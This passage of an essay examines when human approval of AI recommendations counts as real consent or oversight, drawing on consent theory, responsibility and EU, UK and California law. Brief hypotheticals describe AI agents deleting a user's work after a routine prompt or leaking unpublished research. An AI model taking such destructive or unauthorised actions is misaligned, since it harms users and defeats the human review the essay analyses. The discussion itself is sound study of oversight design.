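The patients may still have been better off. Other doctors rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them, and judged those based on drafts to be more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven edited from drafts. The study is small, and the researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts, so it doesn't show how often the doctors would have let a dangerous error through.

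Records from American health systems show that clinicians can resist AI-written drafts easily enough. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at one New York system used only 19.4% of the draft replies available to them. The software also drafted replies to the many messages that staff never answered, but those drafts were not sent, so they were not defaults in the strict sense. Clinicians may also find it quicker to discard a poor draft, since Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing one can take longer than writing a reply.

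Staff also seem to choose sensibly among drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among those they discarded. A few subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Omissions are plausibly harder to spot than false statements, but clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, so a difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two messages and could easily be due to chance.

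Clinical notes are a more worrying case, because a doctor has to sign one for nearly every patient. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 drafts from three commercial products and found at least one significant error in 31% of them. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have happened. The audit didn't cover what doctors changed before signing. At a 31% error rate, a doctor who signed 20 unedited drafts a day would put significant errors into about six patients' records.

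### From one-off choices to repeated approvals

Most people choose a pension plan or organ donor status once, for themselves, and without much expertise. A professional reviewer makes similar decisions about other people all day. These differences affect each of the three routes.

Endowment probably matters less, because the benefits officer doesn't own the claim and loses nothing personally when it changes. A recommendation could still come to feel like the status quo, particularly if the software shows it as already in force.

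The endorsement implied by a default could matter more or less to reviewers than to shoppers. It could matter more because an employer's default, unlike a shop's, is also a sign of what the employer wants, and ignoring it may seem risky even where nobody has ever punished a refusal. It could matter less because reviewers see many recommendations and can learn how far to trust them. An officer who has found several bad errors in the system's recommendations may start to treat its pre-ticked box as a reason for suspicion.

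Ease almost certainly matters more, because small savings add up. Half a minute is trivial to someone filling in one form, but over the officer's 120 claims it comes to an hour of a seven-hour day. Software can increase the saving. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept a batch of suggestions at once.

Expertise should weaken defaults somewhat, since people with firm views need less guidance. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults may affect consumers so strongly because consumers have weaker preferences. But Simmons and colleagues cite research in which changing the default had a large effect even on doctors, in how often they prescribed generic drugs. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the branded version, so most doctors probably had no strong reason to object. A default might influence them less if they thought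 it would harm the patient.

The eye doctors behaved in much this way, correcting clear errors but leaving advice that merely differed from their own. A default on an AI approval will therefore probably have the most effect in doubtful cases, which are often where the deployer most needs a second opinion. The figure of 0.68 is too rough to predict how large the effect would be in a particular office. An agency could measure it by ticking "accept" in advance on a random half of its claims and comparing the results.

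## Does leaving a default in place count as approving?

An officer who submits a form with "accept" already ticked has at least taken an action. Some AI systems don't require even that and go ahead unless somebody objects, which raises the question of whether silence counts as approval. Political philosophers have long asked a version of this question about whether people who never agreed to obey a government have consented to it by staying in the country.

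### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The English philosopher John Locke held that only consent can make a person subject to a government, but few people expressly agree to obey one. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to its laws. This obligation lasts only while the person enjoys these benefits, whereas express consent makes someone a permanent member of the society.

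David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that people can consent by implication only if they think the matter depends on their choice. He thought most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so staying in their country isn't a choice to obey. He also doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. He wrote that we might as well claim a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

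The man on the ship has no acceptable alternative, like Olsaretti's Daisy in her desert city. But nobody asked him before the ship sailed either, and this second problem can affect even an approver who has good alternatives. Suppose a new employee joins an office where the software already accepts every recommendation automatically. The employee could switch this off in a minute, but if nobody has mentioned the setting, leaving it on doesn't count as agreeing to it.

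### When silence is a sign of consent

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects Locke's view that living in a country is always a sign of consent, but thinks silence sometimes is. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change as fully as if they had shouted "aye".

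Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence this way:

1. The person knows that someone is asking for their consent.
2. They have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

The chairman would break the fourth condition by accepting objections only from members who perform a back handspring, and the fifth by having objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Nervousness about speaking up, or fear of losing a lift to the station, isn't enough to break either condition.

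Simmons admits that the condition about consequences is open to dispute. When a member keeps quiet out of fear, we could say either that the member consents but the consent isn't binding, or that there is no consent. Simmons prefers the second description, though he thinks ordinary language favours neither. The first is more convenient for sorting approvals, because it separates an approver who decides out of fear to let a countdown run out from one who never saw the countdown and so made no decision.

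Another objection is that the person may not have been paying attention. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward imagines a board member who daydreams while the chairman announces the time of a meeting. Simmons thinks it absurd that anyone could give binding consent without intending to, but Edward sees nothing strange in telling the daydreamer, "If you did not object, you consented." The daydreamer could have listened and is responsible for not doing so. This is fair enough for a meeting time. It may also be fair to hold an inattentive reviewer responsible for an AI decision they let through, but their silence is not evidence that the decision was right.

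### A countdown, a batch and a setting

The table applies the five conditions to three invented interfaces. One displays "proceeding in 30 seconds unless you object". Another lets the approver accept many recommendations with one click. The third has a "don't ask again" box that lets the system take similar actions in future without a prompt.

| Condition | Countdown | Batch acceptance | "Don't ask again" |
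|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is in question | Only if at the screen | Yes for the batch, perhaps not for each case | Not when later actions happen |
| Reasonable time to object | For simple actions only | Yes, unless there is a deadline | None for later actions |
| Known end to that time | Yes | Yes, the click | None for later actions |
| Easy to object | Yes, if one click stops it | Only if single cases can be taken out | Only by changing the setting |
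| No severe consequences | Depends on the deployer | Depends on the deployer | Depends on the deployer |

If the benefits officer's software used the 30-second countdown, all 120 recommendations could go through in an hour. The officer needs two minutes to review a claim, so 30 seconds isn't a reasonable period for objecting, though it might be ample when an AI agent is about to rename a file.

Awareness is harder to ensure. The chairman can look around the table and check that everyone is awake, but the countdown runs whether or not the officer is reading the claim. During a ten-minute break, 20 claims would go through. The agency could start each countdown only when the officer opens the claim. It could also have the software hold any claim that gets no answer, which would replace the veto window with a requirement for active approval.

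The table makes batch acceptance look better than it is. Suppose the officer selects 40 recommendations, has as long as they like to untick any of them, and clicks "accept all" without opening one. This can meet all five conditions. It is like the chairman saying, "I've made some changes to the calendar. Any objections?" Members who stay quiet allow the changes, but the chairman doesn't learn what they think of any particular one. Simmons's question is when silence gives someone else the right to act. Accepting an unread batch can give that right without showing that anybody judged the cases, so an approval can meet his conditions and still be nominal. If the software only lets the officer accept or reject the whole batch, objecting is harder, because rejecting one mistake would hold up 39 other claimants.

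After a programmer ticks "don't ask again", their silence about later commands isn't tacit consent, because they get no notice of those commands and no time to object. Any permission for a later command has to come from the original tick, which was an express decision.

A looser definition of consent would count more of these silences as approval. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends the idea of tacit consent to government as the absence of active dissent. Citizens have years to protest, so their silence may indicate consent. But if the same definition were applied to a 30-second countdown, an officer who was away from the screen would count as having approved the decision.

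### Whether a default respects the approver's autonomy

Philosophers have debated a similar question about organ donation. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, holds that under the right conditions, people who don't opt out have actually consented by their silence. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, denies this and concludes that opt-out policies don't respect people's right to decide what happens to their organs. He adds that other considerations may outweigh this failure, so a country could still be justified in adopting an opt-out policy.

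Many critics of opt-out systems would rather make everyone choose. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, replies that these critics tend to compare mandated choice after a public education campaign with an opt-out system that had no campaign. People who consent silently can be well informed, while those who consent expressly may not be, as when they tick boxes accepting cookie policies they haven't read. The same is true of approvals. Replacing the countdown with a compulsory click would prove that somebody was at the screen, but most of Anthropic's testers clicked to approve a plainly dangerous command.

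His defence of silence works less well for approvals, though. A potential donor can learn about donation once and think it over for years, but the benefits officer needs new information for each of 120 claims a day, which no education campaign could provide.

Whether people can easily go against a default matters too. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice if it leaves people's options intact and they could easily do otherwise if they wanted to. They must be able to notice the pressure and resist it, and nothing in the situation can seriously undermine either ability. Giving American Medicare patients generic drugs unless they ask for the brand passes this test as long as asking carries no penalty, but a television advertisement that reads out a drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies fails it.

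Time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and submission to perceived authority can all undermine these abilities, and all are common in offices. An officer might easily resist a pre-ticked "accept" on the first claim of the morning but find it much harder on the 110th. A deployer therefore can't show that the default is easy to resist by testing its interface on rested volunteers. It also can't rely on the example of one reviewer with unusual willpower, because Saghai judges policies by how an average member of the group would cope.

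Saghai also says that the test doesn't apply to someone who had no relevant preference, goal or belief beforehand, because it concerns whether people could resist if they didn't want to go along. An officer who sees the recommendation before opening the file usually has no view of the claim. They do have a general goal of deciding claims correctly, and a wrong recommendation would conflict with it, but they will notice the conflict only if they read the file. This is another reason to ask officers for their own view before showing them the recommendation.

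Telling people about a default may not help them much. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies and found that defaults work about as well when their purpose is disclosed. A note telling officers that the agency has ticked "accept" in advance would be honest, but it probably wouldn't lead them to refuse many more claims.

MacKay and Robinson, in *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies*, object to such defaults on principle. They argue that taking advantage of people's cognitive biases is disrespectful because it bypasses their reason. They think it is less disrespectful to make everyone choose, although they concede that this is coercive. Coercion is a stronger objection in organ donation than in office work, because employers may require staff to make decisions and often pay them to do so.

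### How the deployer obtained the approval

In *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, Kiener (2021) thinks resistibility is only a rough guide to whether consent is voluntary. In one of his cases, Carl, a medical researcher, ambushes Alan on live television and asks him to take part in a clinical trial. Alan is a practised interviewee who sees what Carl is doing and could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and agrees. Kiener considers the consent invalid because Carl set a trap for someone whose decision he had a professional duty to respect.

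In another case, a patient called Betty refuses to believe that she has cancer, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. The medical team asks a white nurse from her religious community to tell her to take the evidence seriously. Betty doesn't know about this arrangement and couldn't have resisted the nurse's influence. But the influence only makes her look at the evidence. She then weighs it for herself and agrees to surgery, and Kiener counts her consent as voluntary.

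The two cases suggest a distinction between software that steers the officer toward the evidence and software that steers the officer toward an answer. A screen that opens the claimant's file before showing any buttons does the first, as the nurse did with Betty, while a pre-ticked "accept" does the second.

On Kiener's account, consent is voluntary if the person receiving it could justify to the person giving it how they obtained it. The justification must respect what the person giving consent can fairly demand. A patient can demand that a doctor show honesty that would survive full disclosure, respect the patient's values, and help with the decision instead of controlling it. Penalising refusal and exploiting someone's tiredness or distraction are both forms of illegitimate control. In *Voluntary Consent* (2023), Kiener contrasts this approach with theories that focus on a person's state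 of mind or options.

Suppose two agencies tick "accept" in advance. The first does it only for routine renewals, after checking a large sample and finding hardly any errors, and tells its officers why. The second does it because refusals are expensive and a trial showed that tired officers refuse less when the box is ticked. The first agency could justify its default to the officers, but the second would have good reason to keep quiet about the trial. By this test, only the second agency's default makes approvals involuntary.

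That is a good way to judge the agencies, but it gives strange results when applied to the approvals. Two officers with identical screens could accept the same claims for the same reasons, but only one would have approved voluntarily. Officers may also have no complaint about a default that harms claimants. If pre-ticking "accept" let them go home an hour early, the agency could probably justify it to them. Kiener can allow for this, because he distinguishes what we can justify to the person consenting from what is justified overall. But it means that an officer's approval being voluntary in his sense does little to protect claimants.

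### Whether some default is unavoidable

A deployer might reply that it has to choose some default, so nobody can blame it for having one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that even requiring people to choose is often paternalistic, because some people would rather not choose. He also points out that every shop, menu and website has a design that affects what people pick. Television viewers are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even when changing channel takes almost no effort.

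He is right that something must happen when an approver does nothing. Even with a compulsory click, a claim that nobody answers stays undecided.

But the agency can choose the default. If an AI system recommends stopping a benefit, the agency could keep paying until an officer agrees to stop. Recovering a few weeks of overpayments is a nuisance, but a claimant who wrongly loses the money may fall behind on rent.

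The agency can also let a recommendation take effect by default and record "no objection received" instead of calling it approved. Saunders notes that some defenders of opt-out donation argue similarly that using a dead person's organs doesn't require consent, only that nobody objected. An agency could plausibly say the same about renewing a benefit at its current rate, but it would have a much weaker case for stopping a benefit. In neither case could it tell the claimant that an officer had approved the decision.

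### One general authorisation or hundreds of clicks

Some approvers would prefer to decide once, by setting a rule, than to decide each case. Suppose the benefits officer writes a rule that accepts any renewal that changes an award by less than £5 a week. Of the day's 120 recommendations, 80 fit the rule, and three of those are wrong. The officer reviews the other 40 in 80 minutes and spends 225 minutes refusing the 15 that are wrong, which leaves almost two hours of the day.

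Three errors get through under the rule, compared with six when the officer reviewed all 120 recommendations and had time for only 12 refusals. The rule lets fewer errors through as long as it covers fewer than six of the 18 wrong recommendations.

The authorisation can also be freer than the clicks it replaces. The officer can write the rule when no claimant is waiting, or decide not to have one. By Saghai's test, that choice should be easier to make independently than the 110th decision of the day. But this depends on when the person gives the authorisation. A programmer who ticks "don't ask again" at the fiftieth interruption may just want to finish the job. A developer that made the prompts needlessly frequent to get users to tick the box would have trouble justifying this to them.

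One deliberate agreement can make later silence count as consent. Edward imagines a company whose board members agree, when they join, that anyone who doesn't object to a clear proposal has consented to it, whatever they intended. Simmons makes a similar exception to his conditions for people who confirm that they mean their silence as consent. The officer's rule can therefore give the system permission to act on 80 claims that the officer never sees. The rule can't catch errors in those claims, so somebody else would have to check a sample.

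It is less clear how long such a permission should last. Locke held that a traveller's tacit consent ends when the traveller leaves the country, which is a better model than his rule that express consent is permanent. Under the permanent rule, a programmer who once ticked "don't ask again" could never take it back. Permission for an AI agent to install software for one project should end with the project. It should also end whenever the person objects, because otherwise it would be a promise to put up with whatever the system does.

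A change in the system can undermine the permission too. If an update raised the number of errors among the 80 renewals from three to 12, the rule would let through mistakes at a rate the officer had never agreed to. The officer wouldn't see those claims, so the agency would have to suspend the rule after each major update until it had checked some of the results.

When staff change, an officer's rule shouldn't bind whoever takes over the account, just as Locke denied that a father's agreement could bind his children. A successor who doesn't know about the rule is in much the same position as Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship while asleep.

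The person who wrote the rule may also forget it. Hume thought implied consent requires people to realise that the matter depends on their choice, and after a year they may no longer realise this about accepting those renewals. An expiry date would deal with this if renewing the rule meant looking at some of the claims it had accepted. The rule shouldn't expire too often, or people will renew it as automatically as they used to click "accept".

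## What is an involuntary approval worth in ethics and in law?

The officer's rule gives permission but does not catch errors, which is another of an approval's jobs. Pressure on the approver also affects permission, error-catching and responsibility differently, so we have to consider each separately.

### Permission

*Consent and Coercion* (Ferzan, 2018) treats consent as the waiver of a right. A householder who invites a visitor in gives up the right to keep that person out, but saying "yes" with the visitor's gun to their head does not waive that right. Dougherty (2019) similarly holds that consent to a haircut is invalid if the hairdresser got it by threatening the customer with the scissors, because the hairdresser still has a duty not to cut.

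It is harder to say how serious a threat must be. Ferzan builds on *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (Berman, 2002), which separates two things people may mean when they say someone was coerced: that the coercer acted wrongly, or that the coerced person has an excuse. If someone commits murder to prevent a threatened broken window, they were coerced only in the first sense. Conversely, a driver who can escape a falling rock only by running people over may have an excuse, although nobody threatened the driver.

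A person who consents under threat is usually also the one harmed by what they consent to. Ferzan argues that a threat too weak to excuse harming someone else may still invalidate consent to being harmed oneself.

Suppose a client owes a freelance reviewer £300 for finished work, and threatens not to pay unless the reviewer clicks "allow" on an AI agent's request. If the request is to search the reviewer's email, the click doesn't give the client permission to read it, because the reviewer was already entitled to the money and shouldn't have to give up privacy to get it. If the request is to stop a patient's treatment, the threat doesn't excuse the reviewer for clicking "allow", because losing £300 isn't bad enough to justify seriously harming someone else.

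If the reviewer can manage without the £300, refusing was an acceptable alternative and the approval was voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. Ferzan would still not let the client rely on it. She appeals to the legal maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, and thinks it is enough that the wrongful threat helped cause the consent. Her main concern is sexual consent, but the principle extends naturally to approvals, so a deployer that makes wrongful threats can't defend itself by arguing that they were too mild to coerce anyone.

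Other people may still hold the approval against the person who gave it. Ferzan cites an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which the police get a confession by threatening to beat a prisoner. A court may reject the confession as coerced, but the accomplices it incriminates are less willing to agree that the prisoner had to confess. A patient could likewise blame a reviewer for an approval that the insurer has no right to use.

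When reviewers decide on an organisation's behalf, whether a forced approval gives permission depends on why the organisation needed approval. If an insurer requires review only as an internal rule, a manager with the authority to drop the rule may also be able to force a decision through. But if the insurer has promised patients that clinical staff will decide, it breaks that promise if it dictates what the staff decide.

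An outsider who relies on a coerced approval is in a different position. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss a worker who won't let a vendor's AI agent read the worker's private messages, and the vendor knows about the threat. Bajaj and Tomlin hold that consent under severe coercion is at most partly valid, so it weakens the recipient's duty without removing it. If the threat of dismissal is severe enough, the vendor would need some other strong reason to read the messages. Saving the worker's job might be one, if the employer will check that the agent has read them. If the employer checks only that the worker clicked "allow", the vendor can protect the job by accepting the click without reading the messages.

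### Permission from people who did not read the request

Nominal approvals raise a different problem, because the approver made no decision about the case. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) begins with someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, then wonders whether they have just promised half their income to Bill Gates.

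On one view, a person can't have approved something they never meant to approve. Scanlon thinks this puts too much weight on what was in the person's mind. He imagines a notice saying that his gym is closing and will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. He means to collect his tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give it up, but the owners may still give it away, because they warned him and he had the chance to fetch it. Scanlon argues that having a choice under good enough conditions matters most, whether or not the person makes one.

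How good the conditions for a choice must be depends partly on the stakes and on how much trouble better conditions would cause others. A notice is enough for someone to lose a racquet, but losing half their income may require their explicit and deliberate agreement. A programmer who clicks "allow" without reading may therefore have no complaint if the AI agent renames a file, but would have a good one if it deleted years of work after a prompt that looked like all the others. If the refuse button doesn't work, the user has no choice, so their click can't give permission for anything.

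This account suits people who approve actions that affect themselves. It fits much less well when an officer approves a decision without reading the file and a claimant's benefit stops as a result. The claimant had no choice, and gained nothing from the officer's opportunity to read the file.

### Catching errors

How well a reviewer catches errors depends on how differently they treat right and wrong recommendations. Of the benefits officer's 120 recommendations, 102 are right, so each has an 85% chance of being right before anybody reviews it. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how much an approval raises that chance.

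| Reviewer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Chance that an accepted recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and free to refuse | 90% | 10% | 98% |
| Careful but afraid to refuse | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Accepts everything unread | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The frightened reviewer's approval is worth only a little more than no review. It still has some value because the reviewer refuses one wrong recommendation in five, perhaps the ones that would do the most harm.

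An approval can be voluntary and still be useless as a check. A reviewer who accepts everything out of laziness could have refused, but prevents no more errors than one whose refusals have no effect. Sympathy for the person who gave an approval doesn't make it useful either. An agency may have good reason to forgive an officer who approved cases out of fear, but it should still check those cases again.

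### Blame and the burden of paying

Permission and error-catching matter mainly when the decision is made, while responsibility comes up later, when somebody has to explain the harm and perhaps pay for it. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) gave an early account of why it matters that an outcome resulted from someone's choice. He later distinguished two kinds of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to a person if it reflects their judgment in a way that opens them to praise or blame. A person is *substantively responsible* for an outcome if they can't complain about the burdens it brings them. Ewing classes liability in tort law, which covers compensation for harm, as substantive responsibility.

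The distinction helps in judging the insurer's reviewer, who feared dismissal and so approved seven recommendations that looked wrong. The approvals are attributable to the reviewer, who considered the cases and decided to give in. A patient might reasonably think less of the reviewer. But it would be unfair to make the reviewer pay the patients' medical bills, because the insurer had made it so hard to refuse.

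Colburn thinks Scanlon never makes the distinction clear. Scanlon says that Aristotle's sailors aren't blameworthy for jettisoning their cargo, even though the choice is attributable to them. Elsewhere, though, he makes blame depend on attributability. If attributability is only a precondition for blame, we can infer very little from it about whether the sailors deserve blame.

Colburn also doubts that our intuitions support the distinction. Suppose the swimmer ruins a watch while rescuing the drowning baby. We might praise the swimmer and also think somebody should replace the watch. That could be because the swimmer is responsible in one sense and not in the other, but it could also be because people should not have to bear losses that morality requires of them, or because compensation encourages rescues.

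These are good objections to treating the two kinds of responsibility as hidden facts that our intuitions reveal. They are weaker against the approach in *Morality and Responsibility* (Scanlon 2025), which recommends first identifying the moral consequence in question, such as blame or an obligation, and then asking what would justify it. We can ask separately whether to blame the reviewer and whether to send the reviewer a bill, and answering "yes" to one doesn't commit us to "yes" to the other. Colburn could accept that these questions are separate and still reject Scanlon's explanation.

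When an approval is nominal, it matters why the person made no decision. If their refusals have no effect, their approval is no evidence of how they judged the case. Someone who could have read the cases but didn't bother can be blamed for that neglect, and may share the cost of the harm if they had enough time and a working way to refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had only limited control over the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operators protect the technology's reputation.

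One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the filter problems that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running.

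Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room, neglected the maintenance and failed to regulate the plant. The operators also lacked information more than they lacked freedom, so the concept of a moral crumple zone covers more than coerced and nominal approvals. It can apply whenever people get more blame than their control over the outcome justifies.

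Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI systems, where companies shift liability to users and contractors by putting a "human in the loop", while the systems' providers disclaim responsibility for harm.

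An approval log makes it easy to attribute the decision to the reviewer, because it records their name, the time and the word "approved". It usually won't show the quota, the length of the queue or what happened to the last person who refused.

### When oversight rules protect the institution

Laws that require human oversight can make the problem worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person to the process.

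Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that, by assuming people can, the policies let governments use faulty algorithms that appear safe. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a low-level employee. The EDPS likewise warns against adding a human to deflect accountability.

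The criticism applies even more strongly to reviewers under pressure. Unlike an employee who misses an error, one who notices it but can't safely refuse has done the difficult part of the task, yet still takes the blame for a decision that the agency made almost inevitable.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system and set the working conditions. But the proposal is designed for governments, and a private insurer has no comparable public process. A trial in which reviewers could refuse freely would also be weak evidence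 of how well oversight works in an office that later introduced a quota.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents with a different argument. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every email would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the researcher sets its rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask, and revises them after reviewing what it did. If the agent leaks unpublished work, the researcher must answer for the leak even if not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

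This account assigns responsibility sensibly if the person who answers for the agent had that opportunity. An employee told to run an agent whose rules came from head office did not have it. Calling that employee the agent's principal would create another moral crumple zone, in which the employee is blamed for the agent's settings instead of for clicking an approve button.

### The duty to refuse

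Pressure from a deployer doesn't remove all responsibility from the approver. Doctors, accountants and engineers take on duties to people outside the organisation that pays them, and a patient most needs a doctor to be independent when the doctor's employer would prefer a different answer. A duty to refuse would do little to protect patients if it ended as soon as refusing became unpleasant.

Criminal law is also strict about pressure as an excuse for harming others. Ferzan quotes the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes. Its defence of duress requires unlawful force, or the threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A reviewer who committed a crime to avoid dismissal could not use this defence, however badly they needed the job.

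Moral blame can be more flexible. How much a professional should risk by refusing depends on the harm at stake, how sure they are that the recommendation is wrong, and whether refusing would prevent the harm.

A reviewer can still have a duty to refuse when refusing would change nothing. If a company will issue a denial anyway, a doctor who hasn't considered the case should still decline to sign, because signing would mislead the patient. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading the files, their excuse is weak, since no penalty for reading them has come to light.

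The professional's duty doesn't reduce the deployer's responsibility, though. If the insurer threatens a doctor and the doctor gives in, both can be fully to blame for what happens to the patient. The insurer can't claim that the doctor's professional code made its threat harmless. A junior employee with no professional training, licence or protection from dismissal has a weaker duty than the doctor, so having such employees approve decisions leaves the patient with less protection and the deployer with more of the blame.

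### What the law requires of human review

Legislators in Europe, Britain and California have tried to make sure that human involvement in automated decisions is more than a formality. Nearly all their rules concern whether the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, and few address what happens to a reviewer who uses that power.

| Rule | Power to refuse or override | Freedom from penalty |
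|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent | Required | Required, but for the person whose data it is |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required by regulators' guidance | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Not mentioned, though "support" might include it |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Implied by "meaningful" | Not mentioned |
| California rules on automated decisions | Required | Not mentioned |

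The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, comes closest to requiring freedom from penalty. Consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given". Under the regulation's preamble, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and it is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there usually is between an employer and its staff. In the Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

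These rules protect people who consent to the use of their own data. A reviewer who approves a decision about someone else's claim isn't giving that kind of consent. If the same standard did apply to reviewers, few approvals given under a quota would meet it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people, including claimants and borrowers, the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people generally have a right to human intervention, or to other safeguards set out in the law that authorises the decision.

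The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign each decision. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that EU law still does not make clear why human intervention makes an automated decision legitimate, or whether a person's mere presence is meant to be enough.

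In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan.

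The SCHUFA judgment doesn't discuss penalties for the lender's staff, but they could be relevant because the court looked at how much influence the score has in practice. If a bank dismissed loan officers who departed from the score in more than 5% of cases, that would be good evidence that it draws strongly on the score, even if every officer had a working refuse button. A high rate of agreement would be weaker evidence, since the score might be accurate. In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it, so applying the judgment to a bank that calculates its own scores takes a further argument.

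### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act therefore clearly requires the power to override, but it doesn't expressly forbid deployers from punishing people for using it. A court could decide that someone who would lose their job for overriding the system lacks real authority or proper support, but the text doesn't settle the question.

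Dividing duties between provider and deployer also causes problems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace and depends partly on conditions there. They also expect this requirement to be hard to enforce, because it is often unclear what the right decision would have been. Penalties for overriding the system have even less to do with the provider, which can build an override button but may never see the deployer's disciplinary policy. However, these penalties should be somewhat easier to prove than automation bias, since a quota or a dismissal often leaves a record.

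These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling, which is the use of automated processing to assess or predict things about a person. The rules allow more automated decisions than before but require safeguards, including the chance to contest a decision and get human intervention.

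"Meaningful" rules out a person who clicks without looking, and probably one whose refusals have no effect. It is less clear whether it rules out a reviewer who studies a case carefully, thinks the recommendation is wrong and approves it out of fear, because that reviewer was involved but the involvement did not help the person affected.

California's privacy regulator has adopted more specific rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

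The benefits officer could meet all three conditions in each case reviewed. The officer understands the recommendations, reads the files and may refuse any recommendation, but has time to refuse only 12 a day. The conditions are a good test for nominal approval, because someone who approves unread cases fails the second and someone whose refusals have no effect fails the third. Many coerced approvals would pass this test, because the person is competent, analyses the case and has the authority to refuse, but is afraid to use it.

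Employment law might fill some of this gap. A reviewer dismissed for refusing to approve something illegal could have an unfair dismissal or whistleblower claim, depending on the country and the facts. But such a claim comes after the dismissal, and few reviewers would want to rely on it when deciding whether to refuse.

### Duress in contract law

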